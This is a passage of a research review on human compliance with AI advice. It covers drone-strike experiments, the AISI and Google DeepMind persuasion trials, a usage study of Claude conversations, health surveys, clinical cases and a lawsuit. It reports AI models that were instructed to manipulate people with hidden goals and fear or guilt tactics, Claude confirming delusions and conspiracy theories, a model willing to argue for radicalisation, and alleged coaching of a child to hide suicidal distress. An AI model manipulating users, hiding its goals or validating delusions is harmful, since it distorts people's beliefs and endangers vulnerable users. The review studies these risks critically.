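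*Corrupted by algorithms?* also tested a popular remedy, telling people whether an algorithm or a human wrote the advice, and found that it had no effect on behaviour. This may be because people who are tempted to cheat use the advice only as an excuse, and advice from an algorithm can serve that purpose.

The failure of honest advice to improve behaviour is harder to interpret. One explanation is that most people were already fairly honest. Gächter and colleagues note that people in honesty experiments typically pass up about 75% of what they could gain by cheating. If Leib's participants were similar, honest advice could improve their behaviour much less than dishonest advice could worsen it.

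Another explanation is that advice is weaker than a rule when it goes against a person's interests. Most participants in the coins task gave up money because of a rule, while the honest advice apparently persuaded nobody to give up more than they would have anyway. The tasks are too different to show whether the wording was responsible. An experimenter could test this by telling some people "The rule is to wait" and others "ChatGPT suggests waiting".

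### Why AI supervisors get less compliance but AI rules do not

These results seem to conflict, since an AI does as well as a human in two of the studies and worse in the other two:

| Study | Who gives the instruction or advice | What it asks for | AI compared with human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suri and colleagues | Unseen rule-setter | Waiting, at a small cost | Equivalent |
| Leib and colleagues | Writer of the advice | Honesty or dishonesty | Same pattern |
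| Lanz and colleagues | Supervisor | Unethical acts | Less compliance |
| Xu and colleagues | Supervisor | Moral behaviour | Less compliance |

The difference between instructions and advice cannot explain the differing results. Suri and Lanz both studied instructions, but their results differed from each other's, as did those of Leib and Xu, who both studied advice.

Morality does not explain it well either. Suri and colleagues suggest that the source may matter more when a rule has moral consequences, because people then care about who is accountable. This would fit Milgram's account of passing responsibility upward. But people also complied less with AI supervisors than with human ones when the advice was to behave morally, which leaves no blame to pass on. And AI advice to be dishonest was as influential as a person's, even though dishonesty does involve blame.

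The best explanation is that a human supervisor can judge the people who work for them. Xu and colleagues found that people worry less about being judged by an AI. Lanz and colleagues' result about perceived minds fits this, because people are unlikely to fear the opinion of something they think has no mind. In the coins task, the human rule-setter was an anonymous stranger who would never find out what the participant did, which removed the human's main advantage. ChatGPT therefore matched a person with no power over the participants, which is much easier than matching a boss.

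The robot experiments broadly fit this account. The human supervisors who got much more compliance than robots were mostly in the room, watching.

Still, the account rests on four projects that differed in many other ways, and none of them varied supervision alone. The coins task could test this by having either a human or an AI supervisor see each participant's choice and comment on it afterwards. If fear of judgement is the cause, compliance should rise more with the human supervisor than with the AI.

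### Advice on whether to kill

An AI can also lead people to do harm by giving them false information, without ordering them to do anything wrong. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight aerial photographs, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians and shown for about two-thirds of a second. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians.

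A robot then agreed or disagreed. Participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. They did this 12 times without learning whether they had been right. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. It could not see the images and followed a script in which it disagreed with participants half the time, whether or not they were right.

| | Laboratory | Online |
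|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed answer when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Changed answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answer correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Reversed the decision to fire or withdraw when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

Each trial had only two possible answers, so when the robot disagreed, it was right only if the person was wrong. A laboratory participant who always gave way would therefore have been right on about 28% of those trials. Accuracy fell by 18 points in the laboratory and 24 online on the trials where the robot disagreed, which made up half of the total. Across the whole mission, the fall was about half as large.

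This was certainly over-reliance, but it is less clear whether it was undue by the evidence standard. Participants had only glimpsed the images, and they believed that the robot had analysed them. In the online experiment they rated its ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Those who changed their answers had also been less sure of them, at around 50 on a 100-point scale compared with about 66 for those who kept theirs, and deferring when unsure is sensible if the adviser is competent.

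Holbrook and colleagues reply that people might have realised the robot was faulty, since it said it was fallible and then disagreed with them half the time. But that was a weak warning, because even a perfect robot would have disagreed with the average laboratory participant on three or four of the 12 trials, and this one disagreed on six.

The researchers also argue that people gave way because they thought the robot was competent, not merely because they deferred to it as an authority. Their evidence is that people who rated it as more intelligent changed their answers more often. However, participants gave these ratings after the mission, so someone who had just abandoned half their answers because of what the robot said may have rated it as intelligent to justify doing so.

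The robot's appearance made little difference. In the laboratory, a life-sized humanoid was no more persuasive when it was physically present than when it was projected on a wall. Online, participants changed their answers in 67.9% of disagreements with a talking humanoid, 68.9% with a talking machine, and 65.1% with a machine that gave its verdicts as text. The experiment had no human adviser, so it cannot show whether people would have changed their answers as often for a person who disagreed at random.

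The participants were students earning course credit and online volunteers paid $4.50, and no one was in danger. Holbrook and colleagues showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike to make them take the task seriously. There is some sign that this worked, because people were less willing to follow advice to change their answer from civilians to enemies, which pointed towards killing, than advice to change it from enemies to civilians.

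The content of the advice may matter more when the wrongdoing is obvious. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of research on teams of humans and AI, describes another drone-operator scenario, in which people accepted an AI's advice more readily when it respected ethical principles than when it disregarded them. Holbrook's robot only made claims about what was in a photograph, so people had no such cue. Someone who would refuse an AI's order to bomb civilians could still bomb them if they believed its claim that the civilians were enemies.

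### Advice on moral dilemmas

Moral dilemmas often have no correct answer to check AI advice against. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) reviews research finding that AI advice can influence people's moral judgements even when it is inconsistent. This is a warning sign under the evidence standard, because an adviser that argues for both sides of the same question gives people little reason to adopt either view on its word. However, a person who asks only once cannot see the inconsistency.

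People want more from an AI than agreement. Park and colleagues gave 121 people in the United States and Britain eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. The researchers tailored replies from three chatbots to each participant's values. One chatbot recommended the choice that fitted those values, for reasons the participant cared about. Another recommended the same choice for different reasons. The third appealed to the participant's values but recommended the opposite choice.

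The third was the most popular, with 40% of selections. Participants may have wanted to hear the best case against their own inclination, which would be a good use of an adviser. But the experiment recorded only which chatbot they would ask, so it doesn't show whether they would do what it said. An adviser that uses a person's own values to argue against their inclination could also be unusually persuasive.

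Participants became more cautious as the AI's role grew. When they considered new tasks, they declined to use any of the chatbots in 12% of choices about which one to consult, and in 38% of choices about letting one act on their behalf. These choices were also hypothetical, so bad ones had no consequences.

*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethics, reviews earlier work in which people sometimes rated AI advice as more capable than human advice but trusted humans more on moral questions. This could help explain why Holbrook's participants gave way so often, since their task depended more on eyesight than on moral judgement. According to the same review, most of the evidence comes from single encounters in laboratories, often with just one dilemma. Someone who consults the same chatbot every day has more chances to notice its mistakes, but also more time to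 get into the habit of following its advice.

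## Large trials by government institutes and AI laboratories

In the coins task, ChatGPT was only a name on the screen. In two much larger trials, people held real conversations with a language model, and researchers recorded what they then decided or did. The model advised or argued in both trials but never gave orders, so the results are about influence more than obedience.

### Two weeks after talking to GPT-4o

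The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, studied whether people act on a chatbot's advice about their own lives. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 adults through Prolific who broadly resembled the British population. Each person chose health, careers or relationships and answered 16 questions about it, such as whether they often had difficulty sleeping or felt undervalued at work. They then talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, one of the most popular models at the time. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of them reported whether they had followed its advice.

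The researchers randomly assigned people to nine groups. Eight groups discussed a personal problem with a chatbot, each with a different combination of three choices in the chatbot's instructions: detailed or minimal safety rules, specific or general advice, and whether the chatbot had access to the person's background and questionnaire answers. The ninth group was the control and chatted about a hobby or interest.

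In the eight advice groups, 75.6% said they had followed the advice. In the hobby group, 59.5% said the same.

The hobby group's results make it hard to believe that GPT-4o changed what 75.6% of people did. Nobody had told that group's chatbot to give advice, but it still made about 0.4 suggestions per exchange, and most people later said they had followed them. Much of the 75.6% may therefore reflect how willing people are to try an easy suggestion, or to say yes when a researcher asks whether they followed advice.

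The 16-point difference between the groups, with an interval of 10 to 22 points, is more informative, but it isn't an instruction effect either. The hobby group also received advice from an AI, so it was not a baseline arm. Chatbots in the advice groups made many more suggestions, which gave people more chances to find one they liked. Someone worried about sleeping badly might also have given up evening coffee without any chatbot. To measure how often people would have made such changes anyway, researchers would need a group that described the same problems, received no advice, and later reported whether they had done what GPT-4o would have suggested.

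People were more likely to follow advice if, just after the conversation, they had rated it as surprising. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that they were not just doing what they had already planned, since their own plans are unlikely to have surprised them.

The outcome is also entirely self-reported, and Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that people may misremember or give the answer that makes them look good. A yes-or-no answer also doesn't show how much of the advice people followed, since someone who tried one suggestion out of ten could honestly say yes. The rates by topic were 73.0% for health, 70.5% for relationships and 64.8% for careers, all below the overall rate of 75.6%, so the researchers probably calculated the topic rates and the overall rate on different groups of people.

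Of the three choices in the chatbot's instructions, only personal information made a detectable difference, raising the share of people who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. This effect may be due to chance, since its interval runs from 0.2 to 8 points and it was one of seven effects that the design could test. However, the effect could be larger for a chatbot that remembers months of conversations, because it has far more information about its user than a questionnaire provides.

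### Serious problems and high stakes

People with moderately serious problems were the most likely to follow the advice, but 62% of those with very severe problems also said they had followed it. The researchers also had a language model score how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each chatbot's main suggestion was. More than 60% of people followed high-stakes advice, and the rate did not clearly fall as the stakes rose. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that users do not adjust their reliance to the possible consequences, so developers should build in strong safeguards.

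That conclusion goes a little beyond the data. The estimated trend was downward, and its interval barely included zero. The language model scored the most important suggestion in each conversation, but participants may have been thinking of an easier one when they said yes. Most of the problems were also fairly minor.

A constant rate would not necessarily be a mistake. The formula for the best threshold depends on the harm from following bad advice relative to the harm from ignoring good advice, and both can rise together. Someone with alarming symptoms has more to lose than someone with a mild cold, both from following bad medical advice and from ignoring a suggestion to see a doctor.

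The trial could not show whether people would have rejected bad advice, because they saw almost none. The researchers estimate that 0.09% of GPT-4o's messages were potentially harmful, and a filter replaced those before anyone read them. Milgram's experiments had the opposite limitation, because they contained only bad instructions.

### Did following the advice help?

Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than people who had discussed a hobby. The difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed the advice reported better well-being than people who did not, but this was equally true of the hobby group. This may be because motivated people are more likely both to act on suggestions and to feel better.

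The trial shows only that talking about a problem was no better for general well-being than talking about a hobby. It does not show that people gained nothing from following the advice, which would make their compliance undue by the cost standard. Advice can be worth following even if it does not improve someone's mood within three weeks. For example, a person who rewrites a CV in July may not get a better job until the autumn.

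### One task from first belief to payment

Google DeepMind's trial recorded people's choices immediately instead of asking about them weeks later. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with a total of 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, finance and health. The model, Gemini 3 Pro, had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to oppose a policy.

About a third of participants talked to a model that was told to use specific manipulative tactics ("explicit steering"). Another third talked to a model that was given the goal but no tactics, and was told not to deceive or invent misinformation ("non-explicit steering"). The rest saw no AI and turned over cards with written arguments, which were also one-sided.

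Suppose a British participant in the finance task believes she is testing an AI investment platform. She has an imaginary £1,000 to divide between two funds. The Global Market Fund might gain 8% in a good year and lose 2% in a bad one, while the Future Innovation Fund might gain or lose 25%. She starts by putting £600 in the Global Market Fund and £400 in the other.

She then discusses the choice with the AI for at least five exchanges, without knowing that its goal is to move her towards the Future Innovation Fund. Afterwards she divides the money again and puts £650 in that fund. Because the fund now holds most of her money, the researchers record a "flipped" belief. If the AI had instead argued for the Global Market Fund, they would have recorded a "strengthened" belief only if she had raised her £600 there to at least £800, half of the way to £1,000.

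The platform locks her decision and asks whether she would like a professional adviser to help her apply the strategy to her own finances. Saying yes is the "in-principle" commitment. She then receives an extra £1, which she can keep or invest in her chosen strategy. She is told that her investment will double if the strategy grows by more than 5% in a replay of past markets, halve if it falls by more than 5%, and otherwise be returned unchanged. Investing any of the £1 is the "monetary" commitment. At the end, she learns that there was no replay.

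A participant who invests the pound stands to gain £1 or lose 50p, so investing is a good bet unless she thinks a fall is more than twice as likely as a rise. Someone who put everything in the Global Market Fund was unlikely to lose money, because the fund would return the pound even in a typical bad year. The measure, as Akbulut and colleagues define it, also seems to count people who rejected the AI's argument and backed their own strategy, so it may reflect confidence as much as compliance.

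### What the odds ratios show

The researchers report *persuasive efficacy*, which is how far contact with the AI changed beliefs or actions compared with the cards. They express it as an odds ratio:

$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{p_{\text{AI}}/(1-p_{\text{AI}})}{p_{\text{cards}}/(1-p_{\text{cards}})}$$

where p is the share of people with a given outcome. A ratio of 1 means that the AI and the cards did equally well. In each cell below, the first number is for explicit steering and the second for non-explicit steering. A dagger marks results whose 95% confidence interval excludes 1.

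| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | 1.46† / 1.39† | 4.76† / 3.53† | 1.04 / 0.73† |
| Flipped belief | 2.10† / 1.83† | 3.44† / 3.05† | 1.42† / 0.79 |
| In-principle commitment | 1.34† / 1.25† | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Monetary commitment | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52† / 1.38† | 1.16 / 1.02 |

In the raw counts, beliefs strengthened in 49% of people who talked to the explicitly steered AI and 17% of those who read the cards. That is about three times as many people, even though the odds ratio is 4.76. The effects on behaviour were smaller. In finance, 62% invested some of their pound after talking to the explicitly steered AI, compared with 52% after reading the cards. In public policy, people could give part of a £3 bonus to a campaign group, and 14.7% did so after talking to the AI, compared with 12.1% after reading the cards, a difference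 that could be due to chance.

The rise in petition signatures in public policy, from 34% to 40%, may reflect the same change in beliefs that was already measured. The platform offered people a petition that matched their final opinion, and the researchers counted only signatures that also matched the AI's goal. If an AI moves people to its side, more of them will sign its petition even if it makes nobody more willing to sign petitions in general.

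### Why the AI did badly on health

In the health task, people chose between two invented supplements, one stronger and one with fewer risks. Under non-explicit steering, the AI was less persuasive than the cards, strengthening the preferences of 50% of people, compared with 58% for the cards.

The health cards were unusually good, which partly explains the result. They quoted supposed focus-group reviews, with lines such as "Out cold in 15 minutes!", while the finance cards summarised analysts' views. Akbulut and colleagues also suspect that safety training made the model stiff on health topics. Participants rated it as more repetitive and less knowledgeable in the health task than in the others.

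Differences between the cards also affect how the three subjects compare. The explicitly steered AI strengthened more people's beliefs in health (59%) than in finance (49%), but its odds ratio was higher in finance (4.76) than in health (1.04) because the finance cards strengthened so few beliefs. The trial's odds ratios therefore depend on the cards as well as the AI. For flipped beliefs, the AI did do better in finance (65%) than in health (55%).

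The trial also had no group that answered the same question twice with nothing in between. Some people change their minds after a few minutes' thought, so the total number the AI persuaded is unknown. The comparison with the cards does show whether a conversation with the model persuades people more than written material that anyone could already distribute, which matters to developers.

### Differences between countries

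Every outcome in every subject differed between at least two of the three countries. India differed significantly from the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed significantly from each other in 5 of 12. Participants in India were more likely to commit in principle or with money in the health and policy tasks, even though their beliefs strengthened less often.

This does not show that people in India are more susceptible to AI. For these tests, the researchers pooled everyone in each country, including those who only read cards. If Indian participants were more willing to sign petitions in general, their figure would be higher whether or not an AI had spoken to them. The materials also differed, with Indian participants debating topics such as farm subsidies and gig work, and Americans debating topics such as Medicaid and public broadcasting. To compare susceptibility,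 the researchers would have to calculate the gap between the AI and card groups in each country and compare the gaps.

Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that a British trial predicts what will happen in India. They also show that beliefs and behaviour can change in opposite directions, so a study that measures only one is a poor guide to the other.

### More manipulation, little more success

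Akbulut and colleagues also measured *manipulative cue propensity*, the share of the model's responses that contain at least one of eight manipulative tactics. These include appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency and making people doubt their own perception. In the policy conversations, a second language model classified 30.3% of responses as containing such tactics under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering, where the model was not instructed to use them.

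These percentages depend heavily on the judge. It was correct on about 95% of clear examples, but it agreed with human raters on only 57% of a harder set of mostly borderline cases. Since the same judge scored both kinds of steering, the gap between them is more reliable than either figure.

The explicitly steered model gave more than three times as many manipulative responses as the non-explicitly steered model, but the results were almost the same. The explicitly steered model flipped about 49% of opposing beliefs on policy, compared with 46% for the other model, and donations were practically identical. Most of the persuasion presumably came from ordinary arguments. The non-explicitly steered model's influence was still not fully honest, because the model hid its goal.

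People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged some group or cast doubt on other sources of information. No tactic was significantly associated with behaviour. But the model chose when to use each tactic, and it may have used fear or guilt mainly when someone was already resisting, which could make these tactics appear to backfire even if they helped slightly.

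Explicit steering, in which the model was told to manipulate, did better than non-explicit steering at strengthening beliefs in finance, and at both strengthening and flipping them in health. The researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so they cannot say whether manipulation was responsible. The non-explicit instructions also banned deception, which might explain some of the difference.

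### How the results enter safety decisions

AI companies use such trials to decide whether a model is safe to release. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangers for which it sets a "critical capability level", a point beyond which a model could cause severe harm unless the company takes precautions (Google DeepMind, 2025). A model reaches this level if people could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably result in severe harm. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps this level but still labels it exploratory. It recommends only moderately strict protection against theft of such a model, partly because manipulation causes harm slowly and society can defend itself.

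The company also sets an alert threshold below the critical level. When a model crosses it, staff assess how close the model is to the critical level and plan a response, usually new safeguards. If they judge that the danger is still distant, they may adjust the alert threshold instead.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study of 610 people in Britain. Gemini 3 Pro beat the cards on most measures, but the company found no significant difference between it and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company concluded that the results did not come near the alert threshold. The report does not state what result would have come near it, so outsiders cannot check that judgement.

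That comparison also provides evidence on whether newer models are more persuasive, but the evidence is weak without an equivalence test. Of the 610 people, 421 talked to an AI. If half of them talked to each model, and results were near 50%, the margin of error for the difference between the models would be about 10 percentage points either way, so the study could easily have missed a moderate increase in persuasiveness. Gemini 3 Pro did use manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor.

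The study behind the release decision also covered only policy questions. Akbulut and colleagues reported the much higher odds ratios in finance four months later. Even allowing for the weak finance cards, a company that tests one subject can miss a larger effect in another.

Other developers have begun to assess the same danger. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists harmful manipulation among the capabilities it evaluates, alongside cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. A model's persuasiveness also matters more if the model will accept a harmful goal. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to argue for things like radicalisation, while Gemini 3 Pro agreed to almost any request. The study did not test whether the models' arguments would convince anyone.

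### Is a changed mind undue compliance?

These trials mostly did not measure undue compliance. Participants in Google DeepMind's trial could not hurt anyone, as the harm standard requires, because the researchers had invented the funds, the supplements and the campaign groups. Under the cost standard, the most that participants gave up was a small bonus they had only just received, which people may part with more easily than their own savings, and some participants had good reason to invest it.

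The evidence standard also gives little reason to call these people unduly compliant. They knew nothing about the invented products except a short description and whatever the AI or the cards told them. The researchers barred them from leaving the browser window, so they could not look up the campaign groups. Changing one's mind after hearing several plausible arguments is sensible in that position. The participants also saw little sign of a hidden goal, whereas the volunteers who followed a faulty robot through smoke had already watched it fail. In the finance and policy tasks, participants' average ratings of the AI as balanced and objective were above the middle of the scale.

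Neither fund was the wrong choice, because the better one depends on how much risk a person can accept. The trial therefore measures how much the AI influenced people, but not whether they relied on it too much. To measure over-reliance, the researchers could have given one fund a fee so high that no one should choose it, stated the fee plainly in the description, and had the AI recommend that fund anyway.

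After the AI argued its case, the researchers' platform, not the AI, asked people to sign, donate or invest. In the British trial, people came to the chatbot with a problem and wanted a suggestion. A person who accepts advice in either setting might still refuse an order. In the coins task, by contrast, most people obeyed a rule given without any argument.

Both trials may overstate how cooperative people are elsewhere, because people on Prolific earn money by doing what researchers ask, and in the finance and health tasks Google DeepMind's participants believed they were helping to test a product. The trials could also understate a chatbot's influence, because someone in distress who seeks advice from a chatbot they have used for months may be far easier to sway than someone paid to talk to one for 20 minutes. Google DeepMind acknowledges in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*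 (King, 2026) that behaviour in its controlled study does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

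## Usage records, surveys and case reports from deployed systems

Outside experiments, people ask chatbots about their own marriages, illnesses and debts, and some do so every day for months. They can lose far more than the small bonus at stake in an experiment. Some are people whom researchers would normally exclude, such as children and people having a psychotic episode. Evidence about these users comes from chat records, surveys, medical case reports and lawsuits.

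*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 185 accounts of mental harm that people sent to a support group. Among the accounts that gave the length of use, the median was 12 months, compared with 20 minutes in the British advice trial. About a third of the accounts mentioned an earlier mental illness, and 13 were about someone under 18.

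### A week of conversations with Claude

The broadest evidence comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and two outside research groups. It analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for "disempowerment". The study counts a user as disempowered if the interaction makes their beliefs less accurate, leads them to value judgements that are not really their own, or leads them to act against their values. Deferring to Claude does not count as disempowerment in itself.

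It is rarely possible to tell from a conversation what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning that a conversation was of a kind that could have these effects. They rated each type of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. The approximate rates below come from the study and from Anthropic's summary of it.

| Type of potential | Severe example | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Signs that it came about |
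|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a delusion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgement distortion | User trusts only Claude on right and wrong | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action distortion | User hands over many decisions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Action distortion is the closest of the three to compliance with instructions. In one group of conversations, Claude wrote complete romantic messages and told users how many hours to wait before sending them. Users asked for "the script", accepted it with few changes and came back for the next step. Ready-made scripts like these were the most common pattern, ahead of direct commands.

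Most of these users had asked Claude what to do, unlike the volunteers who wanted to stop renaming files. They may have complied unduly, but there is little sign that they did anything they didn't want to do.

The rates varied by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one type, compared with about 5% for health and under 1% for software development. Software development accounted for about 40% of all conversations, so a chatbot used mainly for companionship could have a much higher overall rate than Claude.

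### How AI models classified the conversations

To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. They used Clio, a tool for summarising how people use AI (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest and described what happened in them. Clio then grouped similar descriptions.

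On a test set, over 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's rating. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because it counts "mild" and "moderate" as agreement. Even a few errors matter when a pattern is this rare. If Opus wrongly gave 1 harmless conversation in 10,000 a severe rating for action distortion, those mistakes would make up about 60% of the conversations it rated severe. The first filter also missed just over a tenth of the relevant conversations, which would make the measured rates too low. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

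### Signs that users acted

When a conversation had at least moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, judgements or actions, Opus also looked for signs that it had done so. Some users said they regretted sending a message Claude had written, with remarks such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Others seemed to have acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, for instance by ending relationships or confronting the supposed conspirators. Most of this second group expressed no regret.

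Regret is an imperfect sign of undue compliance. Users may regret an honest message because it got a cold reply, and they have no reason to complain about a manipulative one if they are pleased with it. Many who do regret a message never return to tell Claude. Sharma and colleagues therefore consider their rates a likely lower bound, although this holds only if they missed more real cases than they wrongly counted.

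The researchers examined each conversation separately, so they could not see whether a user returned a week later or had asked three other chatbots the same question. They also could not check whether the user's account was true. If Claude calls a user's partner abusive and tells the user to leave, the advice may be reckless or correct, depending on facts that are not in the chat.

The study found that users treated Claude as an extreme authority in about 1 in 3,900 conversations, for instance by promising to submit to its wisdom. Among conversations with at least moderate potential, those in which users treated Claude as an authority or were emotionally attached to it were more likely to contain signs that the potential had been realized. However, the same model rated both the users' attitudes and these signs from the same text, so a dramatic conversation could have scored highly on both.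 The authority category also included role-play and many conversations with the roles reversed, in which users made Claude address them as "Master".

### From a low rate to a large count

The Information reported in July 2026 that ChatGPT was close to one billion weekly users, and OpenAI has announced that it has more than one billion active users in all, according to CTV News. Suppose that one billion people each have one chatbot conversation a week, and that signs of action distortion are as common as in the Claude study, at 0.018% of conversations:

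$$1{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times 0.00018 = 180{,}000 \text{ conversations a week}$$

With ten conversations per person, the figure would be 1.8 million. Both numbers are rough, because ChatGPT and its users differ from Claude and its users. The count also doesn't measure severity, since a regretted text to a former partner counts the same as a ruinous financial decision.

### What people say they did

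Most of the useful surveys are about health. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) found that 34% of American adults use chatbots for at least one health reason, and 15% use them to help decide whether to go to a doctor. These figures describe what people ask about but don't measure whether they do what the chatbot suggests.

Gallup and West Health came closer to measuring compliance when they surveyed more than 5,500 American adults in late 2025. They estimate that about 14 million adults have skipped a visit to a health provider after using AI. FOX 29's *AI shaping our health care decisions* gives the share as 14% of the people polled, but 14 million is about 5% of American adults, so the 14% presumably refers to a smaller group, such as those who had used AI for health.

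Few of these people can have strongly trusted the AI. A quarter of Americans had used it for health information, and only 4% of those users strongly trusted its accuracy. That is about 1% of adults, or fewer than 3 million people. Even if all of them skipped a visit, more than 11 million other people skipped one without strongly trusting the AI.

A survey by the health-insurance marketplace eHealth produced a much higher figure than Gallup's. It found that almost two-thirds of people who had asked AI for medical advice acted on it without consulting a doctor, according to Fierce Pharma's *AI medical advice changes care decisions of most users*. The wording probably explains much of the difference, since "acting on advice" can mean drinking more water as well as giving up a medicine. None of these figures separates good advice from bad, so they may include people who sensibly skipped an unnecessary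 appointment.

Self-reports can overstate an AI's influence because people may credit it with a decision they would have made anyway. One woman told PBS that she sometimes works up to 70 hours a week and doesn't necessarily have time to see a doctor about something minor, so she might have skipped the doctor even without a chatbot. People may also say yes to be agreeable, as some may have done in the British trial.

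Self-reports can also understate undue compliance, because people forget, feel embarrassed or never notice that they were influenced. Among Claude users who rated their conversations, those who seemed to have adopted false beliefs gave a thumbs-up more often than average, so they would be unlikely to report a problem in a survey. Morrin and colleagues found that loss of insight (not recognising that one is ill) appeared 38 percentage points more often in accounts from relatives, partners and friends than in accounts from the affected people themselves. They point out that some of this gap may exist because relatives and friends reported more severe cases. There is no reason to expect the two kinds of error to cancel out.

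### Two clinical cases

Doctors can at least confirm what happened to a patient's body. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department believing that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had wanted to remove chloride from his diet and, after consulting ChatGPT, had used sodium bromide instead of table salt for three months. His blood bromide level was more than 200 times the upper limit of normal. He hallucinated and tried to escape from the hospital, but recovered over a three-week stay.

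The doctors diagnosed the poisoning, but ChatGPT's part in it is much less certain because they never saw the conversation. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, it included bromide in its answer and added that context matters, but gave no specific health warning. They suspect that the man had read about a substitution meant for another purpose, such as cleaning. If so, ChatGPT gave him a dangerously incomplete answer, but he was not following an instruction to eat bromide. In response to the case, OpenAI pointed Live Science to its terms, under which its services are not for diagnosing or treating illness.

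Pauz, Kremer and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-supported self-diagnosis and self-treatment of familial Mediterranean fever*, had access to a patient's full conversation with an AI model. The patient, a 34-year-old man, had suffered attacks of fever and severe abdominal pain since early childhood, and doctors had never found the cause. In June 2025 he described his symptoms to a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It gradually settled on familial Mediterranean fever, an inherited inflammatory disease, and suggested doses of the drug colchicine. It also told him repeatedly to see a specialist, and in its last reply said he should start the drug only with a specialist's approval.

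He ordered a genetic test himself, bought colchicine in Egypt and started taking it unsupervised. The attacks stopped for the first time since childhood, but his liver enzymes rose, a possible sign of liver damage. He had to pause the drug and resume it at half the dose. Specialists later confirmed the diagnosis.

A researcher could score this man as compliant or not, because he followed the AI's suggestions about testing and dosage but ignored its clearest instruction. Pauz and colleagues argue that a general recommendation to see a specialist may not be enough when a model also sounds confident and gives doses. That is plausible, but this patient had unusually strong reasons to act alone after almost three decades without a diagnosis. He was right about the disease but took a risk that a specialist could have reduced.

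### Allegations in a current lawsuit

Court cases can involve more direct instructions, but a complaint gives only one side's account. In *Emma v. Google*, filed in early November 2026, the parents of a 13-year-old girl in North Carolina are suing Google over her conversations with Gemini on a school computer. The family's lawyers at the EdTech Law Center allege that Gemini told her she had several severe psychological disorders, helped her plan her suicide and coached her to hide her distress from her family (*Emma v. Google*, 2026). They say she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it by March 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026), the complaint describes adults intervening after the school's monitoring software raised an alarm.

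No court has ruled on these claims. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports that the case has moved to a federal court in California. If the messages become evidence, they could show whether Gemini proposed hiding her distress or answered her questions about how to hide it. The messages alone could not show what she would have done without Gemini, which is also one of the hardest things for researchers to establish.

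The alleged coaching would be harmful whether or not she followed it. If the allegations are true, the harm would be serious even if most children given the same replies ignored them. A court deciding whether Google designed a defective product is therefore asking a slightly different question from a psychologist measuring compliance.

### Refusals leave no record

None of this evidence is enough to calculate an instruction effect, because it lacks both a baseline and a count of refusals. If chatbots tell 1,000 people to stop taking a medicine and 30 do, while 20 of 1,000 similar people without a chatbot also stop, the instruction effect is 1 percentage point. A hospital that treats the 30 has no record of the 970 who ignored the chatbot or of the comparison group. Its records would look the same if chatbots had told only 30 people to stop and all had obeyed.

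The Claude study's rates are shares of all conversations, including those in which Claude gave no instruction, so a rate of 0.018% does not mean that people rarely do what Claude tells them. People also choose when to ask for help. Someone who wants help writing a break-up message has probably already decided to break up, and would have sent some message anyway.

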